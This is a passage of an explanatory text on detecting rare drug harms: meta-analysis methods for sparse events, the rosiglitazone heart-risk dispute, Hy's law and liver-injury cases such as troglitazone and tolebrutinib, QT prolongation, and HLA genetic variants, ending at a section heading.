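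The Mantel–Haenszel method multiplies the drug group's events by the control group's non-events in each trial, divides by the trial's size and adds up the results. It does the same with the control group's events and the drug group's non-events, then divides the first sum by the second. For the two trials, this gives an odds ratio of 1.56.

Both methods assume that the drug changes the odds by the same factor in every trial, whereas a random-effects model lets the effect vary. The most common version uses inverse-variance weighting, which gives each trial a weight of 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the trial's own estimate and τ² is the variance of the true effect between trials. This works badly with few events. The variance of a log odds ratio is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of events in the drug and control groups. A trial with six events split 3 to 3 has a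 variance of 0.67, and one with a 5 to 1 split has a variance of 1.2. The lopsided trial therefore gets about half the weight, which pulls the pooled result towards no effect.

If one group has no events, the variance is infinite. Analysts then often apply a continuity correction, which adds a small number to each count. The usual choice of 0.5 can create a spurious effect. Suppose nobody has the event in a trial with 300 patients on the drug and 100 controls. Adding 0.5 to the events and non-events in each group produces an odds ratio of 0.33, as if the drug prevented two-thirds of cases. A treatment-arm correction avoids this by adding more to the larger group. In this trial it would add 0.75 to the drug group's counts and 0.25 to the control group's, giving an odds ratio of exactly 1.

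Beta-binomial models need no correction for trials with zero events. They assume that the true event rates in different trials follow a beta distribution, which lets them calculate the probability of zero events directly. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, point out that the standard version pools the control groups across trials before comparing them with the drug groups, so the comparison ignores which patients belonged to the same trial. This is a milder form of the problem with raw totals. Their version links the two groups within each trial.

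| Method | Events in only one group | No events in either group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peto | Uses the trial as it is | Gives it no weight | Bias when groups are unequal or effects large |
| Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio | Common software adds 0.5 | Leaves it out, unless corrected | Bias towards no effect with the 0.5 correction |
| Inverse-variance random effects | Needs a correction | Leaves it out, unless corrected | Bias towards no effect, low power |
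| Beta-binomial | Uses the trial as it is | Uses it | Standard version ignores randomisation |

### Trials with no events

Statisticians disagree about whether to count trials without any events. Such a trial contains a little information if other trials show how common the event is. With a background rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial with 100 patients per group has an 82% chance of no events if the drug is harmless and a 74% chance if it doubles the risk, so a trial with no events is weak evidence that the drug is harmless.

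Trials with no events matter more when analysts pool risk differences. In the invented example, the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference is 2.9 extra cases per 1,000 patients. Adding a third trial with 1,000 patients per group and no events reduces it to 2.1. The reduction is reasonable if investigators looked carefully for events, but a count of zero may also mean that nobody recorded them.

### Nissen and Wolski's meta-analysis

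The FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The European regulator rejected it and then authorised it in 2000. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this drug class, the regulator requested a long-term study of cardiovascular disease and death, which became the RECORD trial. Avandia's annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006.

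In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials that had lasted more than 24 weeks in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. They found most of the trials in GSK's online registry, and 26 had never appeared in a journal. Rosiglitazone was given to 15,560 patients, and 12,283 took a placebo or other diabetes drugs. There were 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the control groups, for a Peto odds ratio of 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). There were 39 deaths from cardiovascular causes on rosiglitazone and 22 in the control groups, for an odds ratio of 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74). Nissen and Wolski left out six other trials because nobody in them had a heart attack or died from cardiovascular causes.

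In the raw totals, by contrast, heart attacks were slightly less common among patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) than among controls (0.59%). If the 158 heart attacks had been split in proportion to the total number of patients, 88 would have been in the rosiglitazone groups. The published odds ratio and interval imply that the Peto method, which calculates the expected number trial by trial, gave only about 73. The share of patients on rosiglitazone differed between trials. In the five trials submitted for approval, 1,967 patients took rosiglitazone and 793 did not, whereas in ADOPT, a larger and longer trial, 1,456 took it and 2,895 did not.

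The finding therefore rested on an excess of about 13 heart attacks. If about three of the 86 heart attacks had turned out to be something else, the finding would probably not have been statistically significant. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that small changes in classification could affect their results. Only one of the 42 trials reported expert review of the events, called adjudication.

### Why reanalyses disagreed

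In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) tested how much the result depended on the choice of trials and method. In some of the original trials, the controls took another diabetes drug, so rosiglitazone was not the only difference between the groups. When they kept only comparisons in which it was the only difference, the evidence of harm became stronger, with p-values of 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for cardiovascular deaths.

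Inverse-variance and Mantel–Haenszel odds ratios with the 0.5 correction showed no significant harm, and most of their p-values were 0.10 or more. Exact and Bayesian methods, and Mantel–Haenszel with better corrections, gave results similar to Peto's. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the Peto result was acceptable for these data despite the unequal groups. They attributed the non-significant results, and the smaller harm found in an earlier reanalysis by Diamond, Bax and Kaul that included no-event trials, to methods biased towards no effect. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of the competing analyses, instead describes the corrections that removed the significance as arguably more appropriate.

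Friedrich and colleagues also added 12 trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths and analysed all 54 trials using risk differences. The p-values rose to 0.06 for heart attacks and 0.16 for cardiovascular deaths. In the comparisons where the groups' treatment differed only in rosiglitazone, the increase in heart attack risk was 0.21 percentage points (0.01 to 0.41). Among 2 million users, that would mean 4,200 extra heart attacks, with an interval of 200 to 8,200.

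Another 2007 meta-analysis, by Singh, Loke and Furberg, covered only four trials with at least a year of follow-up and found a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attacks (1.06 to 1.93). Its rules for counting heart attacks differed from Nissen and Wolski's. Friedrich and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.02 when they used Nissen and Wolski's counts and only the adjudicated events from RECORD. Singh and Loke replied that this put too much weight on p-values, because the estimates consistently pointed to harm.

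### The RECORD trial

Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009) reported the final results of RECORD in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*. The trial assigned 4,447 patients with type 2 diabetes to add rosiglitazone to their existing drug or to take two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea. Over an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 controls were hospitalized for or died of cardiovascular disease. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), within the trial's noninferiority margin of 1.20.

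This broad outcome was a weak test of heart attack risk. The 43% increase in heart attacks that Nissen and Wolski estimated would have added about 24 in RECORD, raising the number of main outcome events by only about 7%. For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), and Home and colleagues called the data inconclusive. With about 120 patients having a heart attack, the trial had only an even chance of detecting a 43% increase. The difference was much clearer for heart failure, which led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 controls, a hazard ratio of 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27).

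RECORD was also an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. FDA advisers worried that it had missed events, and the agency required GSK to pay for a second review. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how a team at Duke University searched the original records and found 2,911 suspected events. The team set aside 701 that were duplicates or showed no sign of an event, and physicians judged the other 2,210 from files with the drug assignment removed. The team counted 128 patients with heart attacks instead of 120, but the hazard ratio hardly changed, at 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59).

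The agreement between the two reviews makes it unlikely that biased classification hid a large effect. But reviewers cannot count events that nobody recorded, and follow-up for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was complete for only 83% of patients. The physicians considered the information sufficient for 78% of heart attacks and 45.5% of deaths.

### The regulators' decisions

In July 2007, FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk. The agency kept the drug on the market with a boxed warning, and in 2008 it issued its guidance on cardiovascular trials of new diabetes drugs.

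European and US regulators announced different decisions on rosiglitazone on the same day, 23 September 2010. The European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending all medicines containing the drug. The Belgian regulator, AFMPS (2010), explained that the European committee no longer considered the benefits greater than the risks. According to GSK, the suspension would last unless convincing data identified a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA instead restricted prescribing and limited dispensing to specialty mail-order pharmacies.

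The FDA lifted most of these restrictions in November 2013, after the second review of RECORD. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug centre, as saying "our level of concern is considerably reduced". According to the safety notice *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013), the data did not show a higher risk of heart attack than with metformin and a sulfonylurea. That was accurate, but RECORD's upper bound still allowed a 59% increase, well above the 30% that the FDA by then wanted makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out. The FDA ended the remaining special programme two years later (FDA, 2015).

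### The analysis of individual patient data

The early meta-analyses relied on published or company summaries. Wallach and colleagues obtained GSK's individual patient records for 33 trials with 21,156 patients. In 26 of the 29 trials they could compare, they found more heart attacks in these records than in GSK's summaries. The raw totals were again misleading, with a lower rate on rosiglitazone (1.24%) than in the control groups (1.43%).

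In their main analysis, the odds ratio was 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) for a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death from any cause. Heart failure accounted for much of the increase, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). The table compares results for the two disputed outcomes. RECORD's figures are hazard ratios and the others are odds ratios.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
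|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials, Peto | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
| RECORD, original review | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) |
| RECORD, second review | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient data, Peto | 1.30 (1.02–1.67) | 1.34 (0.60–2.98) |
| Same data, random effects | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) |
| Patient data and summaries of other trials, random effects | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) | 1.12 (0.72–1.74) |

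The fourth and fifth rows count the same heart attacks. The random-effects model estimated no variation between trials (τ² = 0), so the drop from 1.30 to 1.17 comes from the weighting and the 0.5 correction. Including trials with no events did not change the estimate of 1.17. Adding 103 trials with only summary data lowered it further, but these trials were generally small and many had a high or unclear risk of bias. Researchers may also have enrolled lower-risk patients after the 2007 warning.

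The individual patient records were also incomplete. After critics questioned the counts, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross reported in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (2021) that the 2020 paper had undercounted deaths in four trials. They had probably received an incomplete file of deaths for ADOPT, and they had received no such file for the other three trials. They could not rerun the original analysis because their access to the data had expired. The cardiovascular death figures from patient data are therefore less reliable than those for heart attacks.

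### What the later evidence settles

Those who believe the harm was real point out that meta-analyses by GSK, the FDA and independent researchers agreed with Nissen and Wolski. Observational studies also suggested harm, and *What have we learnt from the rosiglitazone saga?* (Montori and Shah, 2011) describes their results as similar to those of the trials. Critics of the delay add that GSK and the FDA held detailed data that outsiders could not examine, and that RECORD reported its final results nine years after the European authorisation. Rosiglitazone had no proven heart benefit to offset the risk, and doctors could prescribe other drugs.

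Sceptics point out that the trials were designed to measure blood sugar and recorded few events, most of them unadjudicated. According to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, control patients were also more likely than rosiglitazone patients to leave early in 66% of the 54 trials in an FDA dataset. Patients who leave early have less time to have a recorded heart attack, so a comparison that ignores time in the trial could make rosiglitazone look worse than it was. Many of the observational studies compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, a related drug that may itself protect against heart attacks.

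Later evidence from both RECORD and the individual patient data establishes that rosiglitazone causes heart failure. The 64% increase in cardiovascular deaths now looks unlikely, since RECORD's upper bound was an increase of about 20% in both reviews. The effect on heart attacks remains uncertain. Nearly every estimated ratio is above 1, but most of the later ones are well below 1.43 and their intervals include 1. The 2007 analysis probably overstated the increase in heart attacks, though it gave good reason for caution. Because rosiglitazone had no known advantage in preventing heart attacks or deaths, patients did not need statistically conclusive evidence of harm to choose another drug.

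### Guidance and recent simulations

Methodologists still disagree about how to combine trials to find rare harms. According to Wallach and colleagues, the Cochrane Handbook describes leaving out trials with no events as standard practice when calculating odds ratios and risk ratios, while other methodologists want to include them to use all the data and avoid overstating effects. An FDA draft guidance on safety meta-analyses gives more weight to the quality of trials than to their number. Wallach and colleagues recommend reporting results from several methods, though analysts should still choose the main method in advance.

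Mathes and colleagues simulated 10,000 meta-analyses in each of 12 scenarios, with event rates of 1%, 2% or 5% in the control groups and a median of three or nine trials. They compared three beta-binomial models with an inverse-variance random-effects model. The inverse-variance model had the most bias and very low power. With three trials, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect more than 97% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

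The beta-binomial models did better, although 5–12% of runs failed to produce a usable answer. With three trials and an event rate of 1%, the standard version's intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time, compared with about 95% for the version that preserves randomisation. With nine trials and a rate of 2%, coverage was 91–93% for all three models. Ignoring randomisation was a problem mainly when trials differed greatly in size, such as three with about 100 patients each and one with 1,000. The version that ignores randomisation did better when the drug's effect varied extremely between trials. Mathes and colleagues generally prefer the version that preserves it.

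The simulation did not test the Peto method, so it does not show whether a beta-binomial model would have been a better choice for rosiglitazone. Its lowest event rate was 1%, ten times that of a 1-in-1,000 reaction, and every method had very low power with three trials.

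## Hy's law and the prediction of fatal liver injury from blood tests

Even a large set of pooled trials may have too few patients to reveal a reaction that kills 1 in 10,000. For some harms, reviewers can look instead for a milder, more frequent injury that precedes the fatal one. Liver damage is the best-established example. According to FDA's 2009 guidance for drug companies, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, most drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused death or a liver transplant in 1 in 10,000 users or fewer. A few thousand trial patients would rarely include such a case, but their blood tests may still show that the drug is dangerous.

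### What the blood tests measure

Liver cells contain enzymes called aminotransferases, mainly ALT and AST, which leak into the blood when the cells are injured or die. Laboratories compare the level with the upper limit of normal (ULN), so "3×ULN" means three times that limit. A raised level alone is a poor predictor of liver failure. Tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug, raised aminotransferases in up to half of patients without causing severe liver injury. Most people's livers adapt to a drug, and their enzyme levels may return to normal while they are still taking it.

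Bilirubin is a yellow waste product of old red blood cells, and a healthy liver can remove far more of it than the body produces. If injured liver cells cause bilirubin to build up, the liver has therefore lost much of its function. In the 1970s, the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that 10–50% of patients with drug injury to liver cells and jaundice (yellowing of the skin and eyes from bilirubin) died of liver failure, at a time when transplants were not yet an option. Others later named this observation Hy's law.

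### What counts as a Hy's law case

A patient has to meet four conditions:

1. ALT or AST is above 3×ULN.
2. Total bilirubin is above 2×ULN.
3. Blocked bile flow does not explain the bilirubin. Alkaline phosphatase (ALP), an enzyme that rises when bile cannot drain, should be below 2×ULN.
4. Doctors find no other cause, such as viral hepatitis, alcohol, existing liver disease or another drug.

Under the guidance, ALT or AST above 3×ULN should also be more common on the drug than in the control group. According to *Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins*, bilirubin must not rise before ALT, and by convention it may peak up to two weeks later. In training slides for trial investigators, Avigan (2018) adds that R, which is ALT divided by ALP (both in multiples of ULN), should be above 5. A ratio this high indicates damage mainly to liver cells rather than impaired bile flow.

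### The arithmetic of a precursor

Suppose a fraction f of Hy's law cases end in death or transplant. If none of n patients is a Hy's law case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of such cases, so the upper bound on the rate of death or transplant is

f × 3/n

With f = 10% and 3,000 patients, the bound is 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same bound by counting only deaths and transplants would take 30,000 patients. The table shows how much the bound depends on f.

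| Share of Hy's law cases that end in death or transplant | Upper bound on death or transplant after 3,000 patients without a Hy's law case | Deaths or transplants among 2 million users at that bound | Patients needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 15% | 1 in 6,700 | 300 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |

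The trials in the opening example had a 26% chance of including a death from the drug. If the drug killed through liver failure and f were 10%, the same trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one Hy's law case and an 80% chance of including at least two.

*Safety and tolerability of elinzanetant* reports that, of 1,113 women who took the drug for menopausal symptoms, none had raised aminotransferases together with raised bilirubin. This gives an upper bound of 1 in 370 for the rate of Hy's law cases and 1 in 3,700 for the rate of death or transplant. Without Hy's law, the upper bound for deaths would have been 1 in 370.

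The same formula works for any precursor if it precedes nearly all fatal cases, researchers know roughly what share of precursor cases become fatal, and the trials detect the precursor when it occurs. The bound does not cover patients who die without having the precursor.

### Plotting every patient

Reviewers search for possible cases with a graph called eDISH (evaluation of drug-induced serious hepatotoxicity). Amirzadegan, Tesfaldet and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Tools to Support DILI Assessment in Clinical Trials*, describe how it works. Each patient is one dot, placed by the highest aminotransferase level during treatment on the horizontal axis and the highest bilirubin level on the vertical axis. Lines at 3×ULN and 2×ULN divide the graph into four parts:

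| Part of the graph | Aminotransferases | Bilirubin | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | Below 3×ULN | Below 2×ULN | Normal or nearly normal |
| Lower right | Raised | Below 2×ULN | Liver cell injury without jaundice |
| Upper left | Below 3×ULN | Raised | Possible bile obstruction |
| Upper right | Raised | Raised | Possible Hy's law case |

The graph shows the drug and control groups in different colours, so reviewers can see whether the drug shifts patients to the right. An excess of drug-group patients in the lower right makes any in the upper right more worrying. A patient's two peaks may have occurred months apart, and the graph leaves out ALP, so reviewers have to examine the full record of each patient in the upper right.

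### Deciding whether the drug was responsible

The guidance recommends repeating the blood tests within 48 to 72 hours of a result above 3×ULN. Doctors then test for viral hepatitis, look for gallstones and heart failure, and ask about alcohol, herbal products and other medicines. Giving the drug again could help establish the cause, but it can provoke a more severe reaction.

*Liver Enzyme Elevations in Plasmodium falciparum Volunteer Infection Studies* describes a volunteer in a malaria drug trial whose ALT reached 4.7×ULN and bilirubin 3.7×ULN. Most of the bilirubin was unconjugated (not yet processed by the liver), which suggested that his red blood cells were breaking down or that he had an inherited condition such as Gilbert's syndrome. The investigators therefore did not attribute the result to liver failure. He also had a fatty liver, gallstones and an undisclosed history of alcohol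 abuse.

Such coincidences could easily make a safe drug look dangerous if investigators don't look for other causes. In trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran, 5 of 6,230 patients in the comparison group had both ALT above 3×ULN and bilirubin above 2×ULN. That is about 1 in 1,250, close to the rate of Hy's law cases expected from a drug that causes fatal liver injury in 1 in 10,000 patients.

### Troglitazone and ximelagatran

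The FDA approved troglitazone, a diabetes drug from the same class as rosiglitazone, in January 1997. None of the 2,510 people who took it in trials before approval had liver failure. But 1.9% had ALT above 3×ULN, compared with 0.3% on placebo, and five had ALT above 30×ULN. Two of those five also had jaundice. If 10% of such cases end in death or transplant, two cases in 2,510 people imply a rate of about 1 in 12,500. This prediction is rough because, even if the 10% is exact, the 95% interval for two cases runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,500.

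In a later prevention trial, two of 585 people on troglitazone had ALT above 30×ULN, and one of them died despite a transplant. From these data, the FDA puts the rate of severe liver injury at 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000. Doctors were urged in four letters to test patients' blood every month, but the letters had little effect on how often they tested. Of 94 patients with liver failure reported to the agency, 19 had gone from normal tests to irreversible injury in less than a month, so monthly testing could have missed them. Troglitazone left the US market in March 2000, after rosiglitazone and pioglitazone had become available.

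Ximelagatran did not increase the rate of raised aminotransferases in short trials after joint replacement. In longer trials, ALT rose above 3×ULN in 7.6% of 6,948 patients on the drug, compared with 1.1% on warfarin. Both ALT and bilirubin were raised in 37 of about 7,000 patients, and reviewers found no alternative explanation for at least 13 of them. If 10% of such cases end in death or transplant (f = 10%), 13 cases correspond to a rate of about 1 in 5,400 patients.

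That estimate may be too low. At the comparison group's rate, only about 6 of the 37 cases would have been coincidences. The excess of 31 gives a predicted rate of about 1 in 2,300. Finding another possible cause in a patient's record does not rule out the drug. Nine of the 37 patients died, mostly without clear evidence of liver failure, although the one autopsy suggested severe liver damage. Ximelagatran was never sold in the United States, and its manufacturer withdrew it from 22 other countries in February 2006 after severe liver injury in another trial.

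The guidance gives figures for two other drugs, which the table includes for comparison.

| Drug | Hy's law cases in trials | Predicted rate of death or transplant at f = 10% | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol (blood pressure) | 2 in about 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Fatal liver injury in a study in Portugal |
| Bromfenac (pain) | 2 in 1,195 | 1 in 6,000 | Liver failure in about 1 in 10,000 users, withdrawn in 1998 |
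| Troglitazone | 2 in 2,510 | 1 in 12,500 | Many reports of liver failure, withdrawn in 2000 |
| Ximelagatran | At least 13 in about 7,000 | 1 in 5,400 | At least one death from liver injury in trials, withdrawn in 2006 |

### How well the rule predicts

The 10% figure comes mainly from patients whose doctors had already diagnosed drug-induced liver injury. In Spanish and Swedish studies published in 2005, about 10% of the patients with jaundice or high bilirubin died or needed a liver transplant. A 2026 review, *A pharmacist-led framework for antibiotic-associated liver injury*, still gives about 10%. The share in a trial could differ because doctors may be more likely to report severe cases to a registry, and trial staff may stop the drug sooner than ordinary doctors.

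About nine in ten patients who meet Hy's law criteria survive without a transplant, and some who do not meet them die. In *Plasma Sphingoid Base Profiles of Patients*, a Swiss study of 28 patients, one of the six who met a version of the rule needed a transplant, and one patient who did not meet it died.

Hy's law is better at identifying dangerous drugs than patients who will die. In 2009 the FDA knew of no drug with Hy's law cases that had later proved safe in wide use. But drugs with such cases often never reach wide use, so false alarms could go undiscovered. For example, the manufacturer of tasosartan, a blood pressure drug, abandoned it after a single case led the FDA to ask for a much larger safety database, so nobody learned whether it would have caused liver failure.

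Amirzadegan and colleagues at the FDA point out that since companies began widely using eDISH in 2000, no drug has left the market because of severe liver injury of this type found after approval. Several drugs left for that reason in the late 1990s. This is consistent with the method working, but companies may also have become better at rejecting toxic compounds before testing them in people.

Researchers have proposed several refinements to Hy's law. *Biomarkers in DILI* reports that an ALP above 2×ULN does not protect patients from liver failure, which casts doubt on excluding them from the rule. The "new Hy's law" drops the fixed ALP limit. *Aspartate aminotransferase and model for end-stage liver disease reliably predict mortality* explains that it instead requires the higher of ALT and AST to be at least 5 times ALP, with all three measured in multiples of ULN. A stricter algorithm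 places patients at high risk if AST is above 17.3×ULN and bilirubin is above 6.6×ULN. Patients with lower AST are at higher risk if their AST is more than 1.5 times their ALT.

Stricter criteria help doctors decide which patients need urgent care, but they can make a trial with no cases less informative about the risk of death. If half of the patients who met a stricter definition died, finding no such cases among 3,000 patients would give an upper bound of only 1 in 2,000 on the risk of fatal liver injury.

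### Where the rule fails

Patients with liver disease may have abnormal tests before they take the drug. Amirzadegan and colleagues describe a trial with 92 such patients in which 28% of the placebo group and 37% of the drug group were already in the upper right of the graph at the start. Dividing each result by the patient's own starting value does not solve the problem, because it makes a fivefold rise from a normal ALT look the same as a fivefold rise from a high one.

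Some researchers suggest comparing each patient's blood-test category before treatment with the worst category during it. In one trial, 13 patients on the drug and 15 on placebo moved to a worse category, which gave no sign of harm. But nobody has established what share of patients with chronic liver disease die after such a change, so the Hy's law estimate of roughly one death for every ten cases does not apply. Other researchers have proposed different cut-offs for cancer trials, but it is also unclear whether these correspond to a known risk of death.

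Some liver injuries do not fit the usual pattern of early liver cell injury followed by jaundice. Fialuridine, an antiviral, caused only modest acute liver injury, but over several months it destroyed the cells' ability to produce energy, which led several organs to fail. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, blocked bile flow for months and killed some elderly patients.

Trials can also end too soon. Half of the troglitazone patients with raised ALT took more than 121 days to reach their peak, so a 12-week trial would have missed most of the peaks.

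Careful monitoring can also hide the precursor, because stopping the drug early may prevent jaundice in patients who would otherwise have become Hy's law cases. The guidance suggests that investigators consider stopping the drug if ALT or AST exceeds 8×ULN, stays above 5×ULN for more than two weeks, or exceeds 3×ULN with raised bilirubin or symptoms. If doctors test less often after approval, a low count of Hy's law cases in the trial will understate the danger.

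### Tolebrutinib

A recent dispute over tolebrutinib, Sanofi's pill for multiple sclerosis, centered on whether monitoring can make a drug safe enough. In December 2025, FDA (2025) refused to approve it for patients whose disability was worsening without relapses. The agency counted six Hy's law cases among about 2,700 people in phase 3 trials, including one patient who died after a transplant. If 10% of Hy's law cases lead to death or transplant (f = 10%), the expected rate is about 1 in 4,500 patients, with an interval from roughly 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 2,100.

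Sanofi had introduced weekly blood tests during the trials and proposed requiring them after approval. No further patient died or needed a transplant, but another Hy's law case occurred, and some patients' aminotransferases rose to between 10 and 60 times ULN. The FDA concluded that weekly testing would not prevent all fatal cases.

Doubts about the benefit also contributed to the refusal. In the main trial, the hazard ratio for the primary outcome was 0.35 (0.18 to 0.66) among the 13% of patients whose scans showed active inflammation at the start, and 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) among the rest. The first group already has other approved treatments. The FDA could not identify a group in which the benefit was clear enough to justify the risk.

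Giovannoni (2026), in *Tolebrutinib liver safety*, asks the agency to reconsider. Giovannoni helped run the main trial and declares other conflicts of interest. All six cases began within 90 days of starting the drug, so intensive testing would be needed only for a limited time. Pharmacies could dispense one week's tablets at a time, and only after a satisfactory blood test. In one patient, ALT rose from 1.6×ULN to 13×ULN between weeks 4 and 5. Monthly testing could have missed this rise, but an injury can also develop quickly between weekly tests.

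There were five Hy's law cases among 2,006 patients before weekly testing and one among 920 with it. Giovannoni acknowledges that this difference is not statistically significant. If weekly testing had no effect, the chance of one case or none among the 920 would still be about one in three. The absence of deaths among the 920 is even weaker evidence. At the earlier rate of one death among 2,006 patients, a group of 920 would have no deaths 63% of the time.

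The European Commission reached the opposite decision and approved tolebrutinib for patients without relapses in the past two years (Pinching, 2026, *Cenrifki approved in EU for secondary progressive multiple sclerosis*). In September 2026, the FDA began reviewing Roche's fenebrutinib, a related multiple sclerosis drug, which also faces unresolved safety questions, according to Alvarado (2026) in *FDA starts review of Roche's multiple sclerosis pill*.

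### Fezolinetant

The FDA has also acted on a case that fell outside the strict definition of Hy's law. It approved fezolinetant (Veozah), a drug for menopausal hot flashes, in May 2023. FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots* lists three trials with 2,859 participants. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reports an analysis of 415 Hispanic women in the drug's trials that found no Hy's law cases. Even if all 415 had taken fezolinetant, that result would rule out only a risk of death or transplant above about 1 in 1,400.

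The FDA (2024) then received a report of a woman who developed jaundice within 40 days of starting the drug. Her ALT was more than 10 times normal, her bilirubin more than 3 times and her ALP more than 4 times. Doctors found no other cause, and she recovered after stopping treatment. The high ALP rules out a classical Hy's law case. The Medical Letter's *New Warning for Fezolinetant (Veozah)* (2024) describes the injury as mixed, meaning it affected both liver cells and bile flow.

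The FDA nevertheless strengthened the warning in September 2024, requiring monthly blood tests for the first three months, and added a boxed warning in December. Under the label, patients should stop the drug if aminotransferases exceed 3×ULN and bilirubin exceeds 2×ULN, regardless of ALP. The agency concluded from one well-documented case that fezolinetant could cause serious liver injury, but it could not estimate the frequency from that case.

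### QT prolongation

Heart-rhythm testing uses a precursor that is less specific than Hy's law. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram is the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal rhythm disturbance. Researchers can measure the interval in small groups of volunteers. In *Concentration–QTc Modeling to Support Clinical Development of Fezolinetant*, one of six people given 12 times the usual dose had an increase of 32 milliseconds, but nobody's interval exceeded 450 milliseconds. A longer interval does not reliably predict torsade. The heart drug amiodarone, for example, lengthens it considerably but seldom causes torsade. Nor does a fixed share of cases become fatal, so the tenfold calculation has no equivalent here. False alarms can also lead companies to abandon harmless drugs.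 Suppose 5 of 100 experimental drugs can cause torsade, and a QT test flags all five along with 15 of the others. Companies that abandoned every flagged drug would lose three harmless drugs for each dangerous one they stopped.

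## Genetic variants that concentrate a rare reaction in a few patients

Hy's law works because a milder, more common injury comes before the fatal one. Some rare reactions have no such precursor, but occur almost entirely in people who carry a particular genetic variant. Doctors can test for a known variant and prescribe carriers a different drug. Until the variant is discovered, a trial with few carriers can make a dangerous drug look safe.

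### What a trial without cases says about carriers

If non-carriers have almost no risk, then

population risk = share of people who carry the variant × carriers' risk

Suppose 6% of people carry a variant, and none of 3,000 trial patients has the reaction. The upper bound on the average risk is then 1 in 1,000. But only about 180 of the patients are carriers, so the upper bound on carriers' risk is 3/180, or about 1 in 60.

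The bound is even weaker if the variant is rare where the trial takes place. In the table, none of the 3,000 trial patients has the reaction, and the company then sells the drug in a country where 8% of people carry the variant.

| Carriers where the trial took place | Carriers among 3,000 patients | Upper bound on carriers' risk | Upper bound on the average risk where 8% are carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
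| 6% | 180 | 1.7% | 1 in 750 |
| 1% | 30 | 9.5% | 1 in 130 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% | 1 in 20 |

If only 0.01% of people are carriers, there is a 74% chance that the trial includes none of them.

Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy, nerve pain and bipolar disorder, can cause Stevens–Johnson syndrome and its more extensive form, toxic epidermal necrolysis, which kills about 30% of patients. The UK guideline *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* (Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of either form at 1 in 400 for Han Chinese patients and 1 in 20,000 for Europeans. At those rates, a trial with 3,000 Han Chinese patients on the drug would have seven or eight cases on average, while a European trial of the same size would have a 14% chance of at least one. The size of the gap is uncertain. The guideline's figures differ 50-fold, but the US label,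 Novartis' *Tegretol*, gives 1 to 6 cases per 10,000 new users in mainly white populations and a risk about ten times higher in some Asian countries.

### How HLA proteins present drugs to T cells

Most of the known variants behind severe immune reactions to drugs are in the human leukocyte antigen (HLA) genes. HLA proteins display fragments of a cell's internal proteins on its surface. T cells, a type of immune cell, can attack if they recognise a fragment as foreign. The HLA genes vary more than any other part of the human genome, with over 43,000 known versions (Nalabothu, Krantz and colleagues, 2026, *Drug Allergy Pharmacogenetics*). In the name HLA-B∗57:01, for example, "HLA-B" is the gene and the numbers identify the version.

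Different versions of an HLA protein have differently shaped grooves for holding protein fragments, so a drug may fit one version and not another. The HIV drug abacavir binds inside the groove of HLA-B∗57:01 and changes which of the body's own fragments the protein displays. T cells then treat these fragments as foreign. The antibiotic flucloxacillin bonds to the body's own proteins, which cells cut up and display with the drug attached. Other drugs may bind loosely to the HLA protein or to the T cell's receptor.

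### Finding a variant with a few dozen cases

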